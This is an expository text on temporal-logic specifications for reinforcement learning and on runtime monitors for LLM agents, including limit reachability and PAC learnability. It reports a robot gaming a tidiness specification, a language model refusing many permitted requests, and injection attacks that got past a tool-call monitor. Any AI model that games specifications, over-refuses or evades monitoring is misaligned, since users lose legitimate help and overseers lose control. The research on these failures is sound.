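An automaton reads labels, so a designer has to turn each relevant measurement into atomic propositions, such as "speed below 4.2". "Speed below 4.0" is a separate proposition, and an automaton built for the first cannot check the second.

Suppose the robot must always stay below 4.2 metres per second, and consider two runs that break this rule at the same step:

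| Step | Speed in run 1 | Speed in run 2 | Label in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | {below 4.2} |
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | {below 4.2} |
| 2 | 4.21 | 14.20 | ∅ |
| 3 | 4.00 | 4.00 | {below 4.2} |

Run 1 misses the limit by 0.01 and run 2 by 10, but their labels are identical, so any automaton that reads these labels gives the same result for both. An agent whose attempts all fail in one of these two ways cannot tell from the specification that the first is nearly right.

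The rule also doesn't distinguish between speeds below the limit. A robot that never exceeds 4.19 satisfies it just as one that never exceeds 1 does, although a speedometer error of 0.02 could hide a violation by the faster robot.

Extra thresholds recover some of the distance. With limits at 4.2, 5.2, 6.2 and so on up to 13.2, the labels sort speeds into eleven bands, which separates run 1 from run 2. But the labels don't distinguish speeds within a band, and five measurements with eleven bands each produce 161,051 possible labels. A designer would also have to decide how much worse each band is, which a single true-or-false objective cannot express. Signal temporal logic keeps the numerical distance as a robustness degree.

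### Labels depend on detectors

The formula G ¬hazard is only as reliable as the method used to detect that the robot is in the hazard. On the patrol floor, the cell's position determines whether the robot is in the hazard. A real robot might use a camera and an image classifier, and then the formula requires only that the classifier never outputs "hazard". If the classifier cannot recognise the pit in the dark, a robot that falls in at night has not violated the specification.

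Vague goals are especially hard to specify. "Always keep the flat tidy" translates into the short formula G tidy, but temporal logic only specifies when "tidy" must hold, so the designer still has to define it. If the designer chooses something easy to detect, such as "no objects on the floor", the robot can satisfy the formula by throwing everything away. A classifier trained on people's judgements may come closer to what they mean, but the robot can exploit its mistakes.

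Language-model agents that act through software tools are a favourable case, because the software records every tool call exactly. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a program that checks these calls against formulas in a version of LTL for finite traces. The propositions in these formulas are tests that ordinary code can run, such as whether the agent called a given tool or whether an argument exceeds a limit. One rule forbids refunds before an approval and refunds above $42. If an agent with approval proposes a $50 refund, ContrAgent blocks the call before it takes effect.

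For rules such as "at most two transfers", ContrAgent keeps the count in an ordinary variable, and the automaton reads only whether the count is within the limit. This avoids the growth in states and suits a monitor, which needs only the current value. An agent learning with a table would still need separate entries for different counts.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on customer-service tasks from seven domains, including tasks that the written procedures forbid. With no access to the procedures, the language model completed 91% of the permitted tasks, but only 32% of the forbidden ones were correctly blocked. With the procedures in its prompt, the model refused many permitted requests and completed only 64% of the permitted tasks, while 94% of the forbidden ones were blocked. With ContrAgent, the figures were 90% and 98%.

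Detection depends heavily on what the rules and labels cover. On 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from the same benchmark, the rules caught about 75%. Correcting the most influential proposition wherever it was wrong raised this by only 0.3 percentage points, and Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to requirements that their rules did not cover. In a separate test with malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs, 82% of the attacks that got past the program involved no malicious tool call. Some only changed the agent's reply. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that harms in free-form text need a separate content check.

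With better access to data, a program can use a wider range of labels. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar program, Agent-C, that can also query the records behind the tools. It can therefore enforce a shop's rule that a refund must go to the original payment method or a gift card, even if the original method doesn't appear in the agent's earlier calls. On retail and airline tasks, Agent-C raised compliance with the policies from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The scores are perfect because the program lets through only calls that comply with the formal rules, so they reflect compliance with the shop's policy only to the extent that those rules translate it accurately.

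## Limit reachability: turning an omega-regular objective into a reward

A program that blocks forbidden actions needs only an automaton, but an agent that learns by trial and error also needs a reward. An automaton accepts or rejects whole infinite traces, whereas the agent has to receive rewards along the way. In the 2019 version of *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn and colleagues used four-cell grids to show that two natural ways of rewarding the agent can teach it the wrong policy. They then gave a construction, called limit reachability, that avoids both failures.

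### Rewards that favour the wrong policy

Sadigh and colleagues made the first attempt in 2014, using deterministic Rabin automata, which recognise all omega-regular languages. A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs, each consisting of a set of bad transitions and a set of good ones. It accepts a trace if, for at least one pair, the run takes bad transitions only finitely often and good ones infinitely often. Sadigh and colleagues took one pair and gave the agent a fixed reward for each good transition and a fixed penalty for each bad one. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the objective with probability 1, then for at least one pair every reward-maximising policy does too, provided the penalty is large enough and the discount factor is close enough to 1.

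Hahn and colleagues refuted this claim with the following grid:

| start | goal 1 |
|---|---|
| goal 2 | trap |

The agent can rest, which leaves it where it is, or go. Going takes it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The objective is to eventually stay in one of the two goals forever without entering the trap: [(FG goal 1) ∨ (FG goal 2)] ∧ G ¬trap. An agent that goes once and then rests forever satisfies this with probability 1.

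The Rabin automaton has one pair for each goal. If the designer takes the rewards from the pair for goal 1, every step in goal 2 is a bad transition, so an agent that stays there receives the penalty forever, while an agent in the trap receives none. An agent in goal 2 therefore gets a higher return by leaving, even though it may fall into the trap, and a larger penalty only strengthens this incentive. Let x be the probability that the agent ends up in goal 1. It gets there directly with probability p. Otherwise it lands in goal 2, from which it returns to the start with probability 1 − p and tries again. So x = p + (1 − p)²x, which gives x = 1/(2 − p). With rewards from the pair for goal 2, the same reasoning gives 1/(1 + p). At p = 1/2 both values are 2/3, although a success probability of 1 is possible.

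Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* that, for some Rabin automata, no reward based only on the automaton's transitions is correct in every environment if the agent maximises a discounted or average reward.

For example, on a floor with no trap, the agent can walk freely between goal 1 and goal 2. Staying in either goal forever satisfies the objective, so a correct reward has to make both policies optimal. Under discounted and average rewards, an agent that chooses between two optimal policies by coin toss at every step is also optimal. But this agent keeps switching between the goals, so it satisfies the objective with probability 0. Extra memory in the automaton can remove this obstacle, but converting a Rabin automaton into a type that allows a correct reward can increase its size factorially.

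Büchi automata have no bad transitions, so a designer might drop the penalties and give a reward of 1 for every accepting transition. As described earlier, average reward can then favour a policy that accepts often over one that is certain to accept. In Hahn and colleagues' second grid, the agent chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action leads to a goal cell and back, so the agent takes an accepting transition every other step. The risky action leads with probability p to a goal cell where the agent can take an accepting transition at every step, and otherwise to a trap.

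At p = 0.9, the risky policy earns an average of 0.9 per step and the safe policy earns 1/2, although the risky policy satisfies the objective with probability 0.9 and the safe policy with probability 1. Discounted reward also favours the risky policy when the discount factor is close enough to 1. According to Hahn and colleagues, the method in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) has the same fault, even though it uses limit-deterministic Büchi automata instead of Rabin automata.

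### Automata that jump once

Limit reachability requires a Büchi automaton, and deterministic Büchi automata cannot express objectives such as FG A. Nondeterministic ones can, but unrestricted guessing can make the probability of satisfying the objective appear too low. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an automaton that accepts every sequence of a's and b's but has to guess each letter before reading it. If the environment chooses each letter by a fair coin toss, every sequence satisfies the objective, yet the probability of guessing correctly forever is 0.

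A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton has an initial part and a final part. All the accepting transitions are in the final part, and no transition leaves it. Within each part, each state has at most one transition per label. The only nondeterministic choices are when to jump from the initial part to the final part and which state to jump to.

For FG A, the initial part can be a single state, "waiting", where the automaton stays whatever label it reads. From there it can jump to "settled", where reading A takes an accepting transition and any other label leads to failure. The agent controls the jump through an extra action. It should jump only when it has reached A and is going to stay there. If it jumps on the way to A, the run fails, even if it then reaches A and never leaves.

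The two-goal grid works the same way, with one jump for each goal. The agent goes once, sees where it landed, and then makes the matching jump. The Rabin method failed because the designer had to choose a goal before the agent moved.

Some limit-deterministic automata don't allow the agent to wait. Suppose a lamp and a radio are both on at step 0, and the objective is that the lamp stays on forever or the radio does. At step 1 one of them breaks, each with probability 1/2, and the other stays on forever. Every run satisfies the objective. But if the automaton requires a choice between lamp and radio at step 0, the agent succeeds with probability only 1/2. Another automaton for the same language can stay in one state while both are on, so the agent can choose after the breakdown and succeed with probability 1.

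Hahn and colleagues call a limit-deterministic automaton suitable if it is good for MDPs in the sense explained earlier. Every omega-regular language has a suitable automaton.

### The product and its end components

The agent learns on the product of the MDP and the automaton. A transition in the product is accepting if its automaton transition is accepting. For the patrol, nine cells and three automaton states give up to 27 product states.

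The product state also records what the policy needs to remember. The cell below A appears once with "need A" and once with "need B", so a policy can go up in the first case and down in the second. In general, for a suitable automaton, some optimal policy always takes the same action in the same product state.

Whether a run is accepting depends on where in the product it ends up. An end component is a set of product states, with some of their actions, such that an agent using only those actions can stay in the set forever and get from any state in it to any other. On the patrol floor, the eight safe cells combined with "need A" and "need B" form an end component of 16 states, without the actions that might lead into the pit. The pit combined with "failed" forms another.

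Under any policy, the run eventually stays within some end component with probability 1. Once inside an end component, the agent can take every action in it infinitely often with probability 1. The optimal satisfaction probability is therefore the highest probability of reaching an end component that contains an accepting transition.

With a map of the environment, an algorithm can find these end components and then compute the best way to reach them, but a learning agent has no map. A robot that has tried to move right from the slippery centre cell fifty times has a 61% chance of never having slipped. If it hasn't slipped, it would wrongly conclude that the action is safe to include in the patrol's end component. With limit reachability, the agent never has to identify an end component.

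### A small chance of reaching a target

The construction adds one new state to the product, the target, which the agent can never leave. It also needs a number ζ (zeta) between 0 and 1, usually close to 1. Each accepting transition now leads to the target with probability 1 − ζ and otherwise follows its original probabilities. All other transitions stay the same. The agent's only goal is to reach the target.

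Suppose ζ = 0.99 on the patrol floor. A robot that always takes the long way makes one accepting transition per lap, each with a 1% chance of leading to the target. It never falls into the pit, so it reaches the target with probability 1, after 100 laps on average. A robot that always takes the short way has a 1% chance of falling into the pit on each of its two crossings per lap. It usually falls in before it reaches the target, so its probability of reaching the target is about 1/3.

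| Route | Satisfaction probability | Target, ζ = 0.9 | Target, ζ = 0.99 | Target, ζ = 0.999 | Target, ζ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long way | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Short way | 0 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The long way is better for every ζ, and as ζ approaches 1, the probability of reaching the target approaches the satisfaction probability. With an ordinary discount factor of 0.99, the other route scored higher because the long way's two extra moves lowered its value. With limit reachability, the number of steps between accepting transitions makes no difference.

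For the same reason, this reward ranks the two policies in the gambling grid correctly. The safe policy reaches the target with probability 1 and the risky one with probability p, regardless of how often each takes an accepting transition.

A separate program, the interpreter, runs the automaton on the labels that the agent observes and offers the jumps together with the ordinary actions. The learner therefore doesn't have to build the enlarged product, which would require knowing the transition probabilities. At each accepting transition, with probability 1 − ζ, the interpreter gives the agent a reward of 1 and ends the training episode. Without discounting, the expected reward is the probability of reaching the target, so the entries of the Q-learning table directly estimate the satisfaction probability.

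An agent that always chooses an action with the highest value can still fail to reach the target. Suppose a product state has two actions that both lead back to it, and only one of them takes an accepting transition. Both actions have value 1, because the agent can still reach the target after taking the non-accepting one, but it never will if it takes that action every time. Hahn and colleagues solve this by having the agent choose at random among all the actions with the highest value.

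### Why a large enough ζ gives the right policy

For each policy, the proof compares *sat*, the probability that the policy's run in the product is accepting, with *reach*, the probability that the run reaches the target. The proof need only consider policies that always take the same action in the same product state, because for each of the two goals, some policy of this kind is optimal.

Once the policy is fixed, the product moves only by chance. With probability 1 it eventually enters a closed set, a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. If the closed set contains an accepting transition, the run takes it infinitely often, with the same chance of reaching the target each time, so it reaches the target with probability 1. If the set contains no accepting transition, the run cannot reach the target from inside it. Every accepting run therefore leads to the target, and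 *reach* is at least as large as *sat*.

*Reach* can be larger because a run may take some accepting transitions on its way to a closed set that has none. If it takes k of them, the probability that one leads to the target is 1 − ζᵏ, which is at most k(1 − ζ). Let f be the expected number of accepting transitions before the run enters a closed set. Averaging over all runs gives:

sat ≤ reach ≤ sat + (1 − ζ)·f

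For any one policy f is finite, so the gap between the two probabilities shrinks to zero as ζ approaches 1.

To choose the right policy, the agent needs the gap to be smaller than the differences between policies. There are only finitely many policies of the kind considered here. Let f_max be the largest f of any of them from any state, and let δ be the difference in *sat* between the best policy and the best of those that are not optimal. Suppose that (1 − ζ)·f_max is smaller than δ. Then for any policy that is not optimal, which the next line calls "weak":

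reach(weak) ≤ sat(weak) + (1 − ζ)·f_max < sat(weak) + δ ≤ sat(best) ≤ reach(best)

Therefore, for every ζ above some threshold, any policy that maximises the probability of reaching the target also maximises the satisfaction probability in the product, which proves the main theorem. Because the automaton is suitable, such a policy is also optimal for the original objective.

For example, suppose f_max = 20 and δ = 0.01. Then 1 − ζ must be less than 0.01/20 = 0.0005, so ζ must be above 0.9995, and only about one accepting transition in 2,000 earns a reward. A patrol robot that completes a lap every twelve steps would wait 24,000 steps on average for its first reward. The agent cannot compute the threshold because f_max and δ depend on transition probabilities it does not know. This limits what anyone can guarantee about a learned policy.

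The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. If some policy satisfies the objective with probability 1, every ζ between 0 and 1 works. A policy that reaches the target with probability 1 has no chance of entering a closed set that has no accepting transitions, so it also satisfies the objective with probability 1. This is why the long way did better in every column of the table above.

*Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (2022) calls the result the Limit Reachability Theorem and states it for good-for-MDPs Büchi automata in general. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) concludes that an algorithm that is certain to learn in the limit how best to reach a target can do the same for every omega-regular objective. The proof uses only the accepting transitions, not the formula itself, which suggests that the same technique might work for richer specification languages.

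### Misleading accepting transitions

Hahn and colleagues built a model called "deferred" to show the effect that accepting transitions outside an end component can have. The agent chooses once between two chains of states. The chain for action a has twenty accepting transitions and then ends in a loop without any. The chain for action b has no accepting transitions until its final loop, which is accepting. Action b satisfies the objective with probability 1 and action a with probability 0.

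If the agent chooses *a*, it still reaches the target if one of the twenty transitions leads there, which has probability 1 − ζ²⁰. This is 0.88 at ζ = 0.9, 0.18 at ζ = 0.99 and 0.002 at ζ = 0.9999. *b* has value 1, so it is better for every ζ, as the theorem requires.

When ζ is small, however, the two values are almost equal, differing by about one millionth at ζ = 0.5. The learning software treats values that differ by less than a set tolerance as equal and then chooses between the actions at random, so the resulting policy satisfied the objective with probability 0.5. As ζ increased, this probability jumped to 1 once the difference between the learned values reached the tolerance. With the default tolerance of 0.01, this would happen at a ζ of about 0.79 if the learned values were exact.

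The error would be worse if b succeeded only half the time. Action a would then have the higher value for every ζ below about 0.966, so with any such ζ even a perfect learner would choose a policy that never satisfies the objective.

### The 2019 experiments

Hahn and colleagues implemented the method in a program called Mungojerrie and tested it with Q-learning on 24 models. Mungojerrie also contains a model checker, which has full access to the MDP and computes the true probability that the learned policy satisfies the objective. The default ζ was 0.99, with 20,000 training episodes. The table gives averages over three trials for some of the models.

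| Model | MDP states | Product states | True probability | Learner's estimate | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| twoPairs (the two-goal grid) | 4 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| riskReward (the gambling grid) | 4 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1.47 |
| threeWayDuel | 10 | 13 | 0.397 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| frozenSmall | 16 | 48 | 0.823 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| rps1 | 121 | 130 | 0.768 | 0.76 | 5.21 |
| othergrid40 | 1,600 | 14,401 | 1 | 0.99 | 87.90 |
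| doublegrid12 | 20,736 | 62,207 | 1 | 1 | 717.6 |
| mutual4-15 | 27,600 | 780,504 | 1 | 1 | 3.61 |

The agent learned an optimal policy on both grids where the earlier rewards had failed. Size alone did not determine how hard a model was. The largest model, of a protocol that prevents several processes from using a shared resource at once, took less than four seconds. The doublegrid12 model, in which two agents cross a grid at the same time, has a product less than a tenth as large but took twelve minutes and 300,000 episodes.

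The learned policy was suboptimal only on rps1, by about 0.01. Hahn and colleagues attribute this to the many policies with nearly the same value. In terms of the theorem, such a model has a very small δ, so it needs ζ very close to 1.

These results are encouraging, but in 20 of the 24 models the learned policy satisfied the objective with probability 1, which is the easier case because every ζ is then correct in theory. Hahn and colleagues also changed the settings from model to model. For example, they set ζ to 0.95 for some grids with wind and to 0.9999 for othergrid40, where the agent collects three types of coupon while avoiding penalties. Someone with a new environment and no model checker would have to find such settings without being able to check the result this way.

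The choice of automaton also matters, because a limit-deterministic automaton may offer a very large number of jumps, and a wrong jump cannot be undone. This is hardly a problem for a planner, which can work backwards from the end components, but a learner has to find the right jump by trial and error. In their paper on good-for-MDPs automata, Hahn and colleagues therefore construct "slim" automata, which never offer more than two choices at a time.

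*Mungojerrie* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2021) compares two automata for the objective (FG x) ∨ (GF y), which requires x to hold forever from some point on or y to hold infinitely often. In the test model, the agent enters one of two long chains at random. In one chain it sees x for a long time and then only y, and the other chain reverses the order. One automaton makes it easy for the agent to commit to "x forever" too early. After 2,000 episodes, agents with this automaton usually had a policy that succeeded with probability 0.5, while agents with the other automaton reliably learned to succeed with probability 1.

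### Paying the agent sooner

When ζ is close to 1, the agent rarely receives a reward, and only at the end of an episode. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) derives two rewards that arrive sooner and rank the policies the same way.

One of them gives a reward of 1 for every accepting transition but still ends the episode with probability 1 − ζ each time. Each accepting transition leads to the target with probability 1 − ζ, so the probability of reaching the target is 1 − ζ times the expected number of accepting transitions. The expected total reward equals that expected number, which is the old value divided by 1 − ζ. At ζ = 0.99, the long way on the patrol floor has an expected total reward of 100, and the short way about 33.

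The other reward leaves out the target. It gives 1 for the first accepting transition, ζ for the next, then ζ² and so on. The long way is again worth 1 + ζ + ζ² + … = 100. This reward is discounted only when the agent takes an accepting transition, so a longer route does not reduce the total.

In *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues compared these rewards with the original and with the faulty reward of 1 per accepting transition. They ran Q-learning 207,900 times on eleven of the 2019 models, varying ζ and the other settings. For each reward, they kept the settings that gave the starting state a value within 5% of the highest, then looked for the fastest of these. The table shows times in seconds for three of the models, counting only settings that also led to a policy within 1% of the optimum.

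| Model | Original: pay at the target | Pay 1 each time until the target | Pay 1, ζ, ζ², … | Pay 1 each time, no target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grid5x5 | 1.56 | 7.34 | 0.46 | 20.69 |
| frozenLarge | 0.94 | 8.98 | 2.08 | 25.34 |
| windyStoch | 52.28 | 56.57 | 4.28 | 67.55 |

The original reward scheme and the one with shrinking rewards performed about equally well overall. Giving a reward of 1 each time until the target is reached did worse because the total varies widely between episodes. At ζ = 0.99, a robot on the long way collects 100 on average, with a standard deviation of almost 100. Q-learning tends to overestimate values when rewards vary, and with this scheme some of its estimates were about 3.5 times too high.

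In these experiments the agents used a discount factor of 0.99999, whereas the 2019 experiments had no discounting. Hahn and colleagues explain how leaving it out can make an overestimate permanent. Suppose a state offers one action that may lead to the target or to a dead end, and another that does nothing. A few lucky successes can push the table entry for the first action far too high. If the agent then does nothing for several steps, the entry for doing nothing rises towards that value, because Q-learning updates it towards the highest entry in the state. Later failures correct the first action's entry, but without discounting the entry for doing nothing can never fall, since the highest entry is always at least as high, whereas even a slight discount lets it decline.

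Q-learning was slower with the faulty reward than with either the original or the shrinking rewards on all eleven models, but it still found good policies. On the gambling grid it found the safe policy, although the risky policy scores higher under the faulty reward. Hahn and colleagues conclude that Q-learning had not yet converged to the policy that maximises this reward.

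## What learning from infinite-horizon objectives can guarantee

Limit reachability gives the right policy for every ζ above some threshold, but the threshold depends on transition probabilities that the agent does not know. For any ζ a designer picks, even a perfect learner gets a bad policy in some environments.

Suppose a robot stands on a narrow shelf and must never fall, written G ¬fallen. At each step it can stay put, and fall with probability p > 0, or jump to a wide shelf, and fall with probability 0.1. Once on the wide shelf, it is safe for ever. Jumping at once satisfies the objective with probability 0.9, while staying put for ever satisfies it with probability 0 because the robot eventually falls.

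Every step before a fall is an accepting transition. With limit reachability, a robot that jumps at once therefore reaches the target with a probability of about 0.9, and one that always stays put reaches it with probability (1 − ζ)/(1 − ζ(1 − p)):

| ζ | Staying put, p = 0.01 | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.990 | 0.9999 |
| 0.9999 | 0.010 | 0.50 | 0.990 |
| 0.999999 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.50 |

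Wherever the table entry is above 0.9, the learner prefers to stay put and eventually falls. A larger ζ corrects this for the values of p in the table, but a smaller p brings the error back. An agent could raise ζ as it learns, but it could not tell when it had passed the threshold. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, by Alur, Bansal and colleagues, notes that people in practice choose a large default value.

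### Why no fixed number of samples is enough

Even with a suitable ζ, the agent has to find out what its actions do. Suppose the robot has two rails instead of the wide shelf, and at each step it holds either the left or the right one. One rail is firm, and the other gives way with probability p each time the robot holds it. The environment has two states, "on the shelf" and "fallen". A robot that always holds the firm rail satisfies the objective with probability 1, while one that always holds the loose rail satisfies it with probability 0 for any p > 0.

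Suppose the robot tries the rails N times in total without falling and must then commit to a policy. Under any policy, it will hold at least one rail infinitely often, and it will fall if that rail is the loose one. So every policy is bad, meaning it succeeds with probability at most 1/2, either when the left rail is loose or when the right one is. In both cases, the robot gets through the N trials without falling with probability at least (1 − p)^N. Therefore, in at least one case, the learner produces a bad policy with probability at least (1 − p)^N/2.

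To keep this probability below δ, the learner needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples. For δ = 0.1, that is 161 samples if p is 0.01, 1,609 if p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. A learner that does not know p cannot tell how many samples it needs, so it can never stop and be confident in its policy.

The usual standard for such confidence is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. A designer chooses an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm must return a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples it needs may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and the same bound must hold in every environment of that size.

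Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if there is a number H such that the first H labels of any trace determine whether the trace satisfies it. "Reach A within twenty steps" is finitary, but "eventually reach A", "never fall" and the patrol formula are not.

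The proof generalizes the loose-rail example to every formula that is not finitary. Each such formula has a trace that ends in a repeating block, and after any number of repetitions, the same continuation would change the trace from accepted to rejected or from rejected to accepted. For the patrol, the repeating block is a lap and the continuation is a fall into the pit. For "eventually reach A", the block is a step outside A and the continuation is a visit to A.

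Yang and colleagues build two environments in which the agent loops until, with probability p per pass, it leaves. One action then leads to success and the other to failure, and the environments differ only in which action does which. The agent can't tell them apart until it has left the loop. This gives the same bound of log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples, even for a learner with a generative model, which is a simulator that can sample any action in any state.

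An agent can learn to satisfy a finitary formula by maximising the total reward over H steps, for which PAC algorithms exist. A designer can therefore regain the PAC guarantee by adding a deadline, but the automaton then needs a state for every step it counts.

Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms, including limit reachability, on the objective of eventually reaching a state. They varied p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and measured how many samples each algorithm needed to find a policy within 0.1 of the optimum nine times in ten. For every algorithm, that number rose steeply as p fell.

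Discounted reward avoids the problem because a tiny chance of leaving a state for good barely changes the return. An agent that mistakes a slightly loose rail for the firm one therefore loses little, and an agent whose loose rail fails often enough to matter will soon notice. Yang's 2025 thesis generalises this point. An objective is PAC-learnable if an algorithm can compute it and it is continuous, meaning that traces that agree for long enough must have nearly equal values. A true-or-false objective that depends on the infinite future is not continuous, because two traces can agree for a million steps and still have values of 0 and 1.

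Fixing ζ does not have the same effect as discounting. For "eventually reach A", the automaton takes an accepting transition at every step once the agent has reached A, and none before. Without discounting, the probability of reaching the target is therefore exactly the probability of reaching A, whatever ζ is, so the agent still faces the original problem. This counts against Yang and colleagues' conjecture that relaxed objectives of this sort are PAC-learnable at any fixed setting.

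### No discounted reward works for all probabilities

Agents can learn to maximise discounted rewards with guarantees, but Alur and colleagues proved that even reachability, the objective of eventually reaching a goal, cannot be translated into a discounted reward without using the transition probabilities. Such a translation would have to use only the states, actions and labels to produce a reward and a discount factor for which every optimal policy also maximises the probability of reaching the goal, whatever the transition probabilities are. This is impossible even if the reward may depend on the entire past.

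Suppose a robot has to cross a river. It can jump, which may fail and leave it in the water permanently, or it can wait for a ferry. If the jump always succeeds and the ferry never comes, the reward must give a strictly higher return for jumping than for waiting.

Now suppose the ferry comes with a tiny probability at each step, and the jump fails with a tiny probability. A robot that waits will cross with probability 1, but usually so late that its discounted return is almost the same as if it had waited forever. The chance of failure lowers the return from jumping only slightly, so jumping still has the higher return if both probabilities are small enough. But the best policy is now to wait, because the jump sometimes fails and the ferry always comes eventually.

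For example, suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 when it crosses, the jump succeeds nine times in ten, and the ferry comes with probability 0.001 per step. At γ = 0.99, jumping is worth 0.9 and waiting 0.09. At γ = 0.9999, waiting is worth 0.909, which is more than jumping, so the ranking is correct. But if the ferry comes only once in 100,000 steps on average, waiting is again worth 0.09 at the same γ.

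Limit reachability also adds a target state to the environment, so it is not a translation of this kind. Alur and colleagues show that adding states does not remove the difficulty. They consider constructions that simulate each step of a modified environment using at most one step in the real one. No such construction can turn "never fall" into a discounted reward whose nearly optimal policies are always nearly optimal for the objective, because discounted rewards tolerate small errors in the transition probabilities and "never fall" does not. If the robot believes that the firm rail fails one time in a billion and that the loose rail never does, its errors are tiny, but the policy it computes will certainly fail.

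Average reward does better, because a reward machine can give a reward of 0 until the robot has crossed and 1 per step afterwards, which makes the average equal the probability of crossing. Recurring visits are harder, and Alur and colleagues proved that no reward machine that reads only labels is correct for GF A in every environment. A trace on which A is true at every step must have a higher average than one on which A is never true, by some fixed margin. But a trace on which A is true once in a million steps has nearly the same average as one on which it is never true. A policy that has a small chance of failing and otherwise stays in A will therefore get a higher average than one that is certain to keep visiting A but does so rarely.

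### Sample bounds for a designer who knows more

The impossibility results assume that the learner knows nothing about the transition probabilities. A little extra knowledge is enough for a PAC guarantee. Suppose the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01. If the robot then holds a rail 459 times without falling, the designer can be 99% confident that the rail is firm.

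*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) measures the missing knowledge with a quantity called the ε-recurrence time. Under a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, a run eventually enters a closed set. The policy's ε-recurrence time is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the first T steps visit every state in some closed set at least twice. The environment's ε-recurrence time is the largest of these values over all such policies.

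After T steps, the agent has probably seen the behaviour that will continue for ever. For a robot that always holds the loose rail, the closed set is "fallen". With ε = 0.05, T is about 300 if the rail gives way one time in a hundred and about 30,000 if it gives way one time in ten thousand. A rare event therefore makes T large, even in an environment with only two states.

Their algorithm, ω-PAC, learns a model of the product of the environment and the automaton:

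1. It counts how often it has tried each action in each state, and treats a pair as known after k tries.
2. It builds a model with the observed frequencies for known pairs. Every unknown pair leads to an imaginary state where the objective is satisfied.
3. It computes the best policy in this model, follows it for T steps from the start and updates the counts.
4. It stops when it knows every pair that the agent could meet within T steps.

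The imaginary state makes unknown actions attractive, so the agent explores without a separate exploration rule. With a suitable k, the final policy is within 6ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ. The agent follows policies worse than 9ε from the optimum for at most on the order of |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. If a rare event becomes ten times rarer, T grows about tenfold and the bound grows about a thousandfold.

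The designer has to supply T, and Perez and colleagues derive an upper bound on it from the smallest transition probability, but this bound can be extremely loose. They tested the algorithm on a small grid with a trap, where the agent has to visit two cells infinitely often. The product has twelve states and four actions, and T is 19, but with a smallest probability of 0.2, their formula would give a bound of about 22 billion.

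Even with the true T, the formula for k requires about 71 million tries per pair for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, and the guarantee is only that the policy is within 0.3 of the optimum. The program took about 40 minutes. Every observed run produced an optimal policy, which suggests that k is larger than it needs to be.

Another kind of guarantee concerns performance during learning. In *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024) define regret as the total shortfall, over all episodes, between the current policy's probability of satisfying the specification and the best policy's. If the best policy succeeds with probability 0.9 and the current one with probability 0.6, the episode adds 0.3 to the regret. Their algorithm's regret after K episodes grows roughly as the square root of K, so the average shortfall per episode halves when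 the number of episodes quadruples.

The designer must supply a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities. The agent uses this bound to learn which transitions are possible, and can then reduce the LTL formula to reaching some states while avoiding others. Each episode has a deadline because a policy that gets stuck could otherwise keep the episode from ending. Majumdar and colleagues can compute when the average shortfall is small enough to stop, which would not be possible with a guarantee that holds only in the limit. A small average still allows some bad policies, and *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* points out that infinitely many policies may be suboptimal.

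### How much knowledge is necessary

Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints*, nearly determine how many samples a learner needs for constrained recurrence. In this setting, the agent maximises the probability of visiting one set of states infinitely often, subject to visiting another set infinitely often with at least a given probability.

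A constraint of this kind can express a trade-off that a single objective hides. In one example, a safe action reaches the target half the time, and a riskier one is more likely to reach it but enters an unsafe state 40% of the time. If the designer requires 90% safety, the best policy takes the risky action with probability 1/4. Sometimes the agent must make such a random choice once and then stick to it. Suppose it can stay in either of two rooms. Its objective is to visit room 1 infinitely often, but the constraint requires it to visit room 1 only finitely often with probability 0.9. An agent that picks a room at random at every step will keep visiting room 1, so it violates the constraint. An agent that picks at random once, at the start, and settles in room 2 with probability 0.9 meets the constraint and achieves the objective with probability 0.1.

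The algorithm looks for maximal end components, which are end components not contained in a larger one. An agent can keep visiting every state of such a component, so the algorithm can shrink each one to a single state with an extra action, "stay". The problem then becomes one of reaching the right components.

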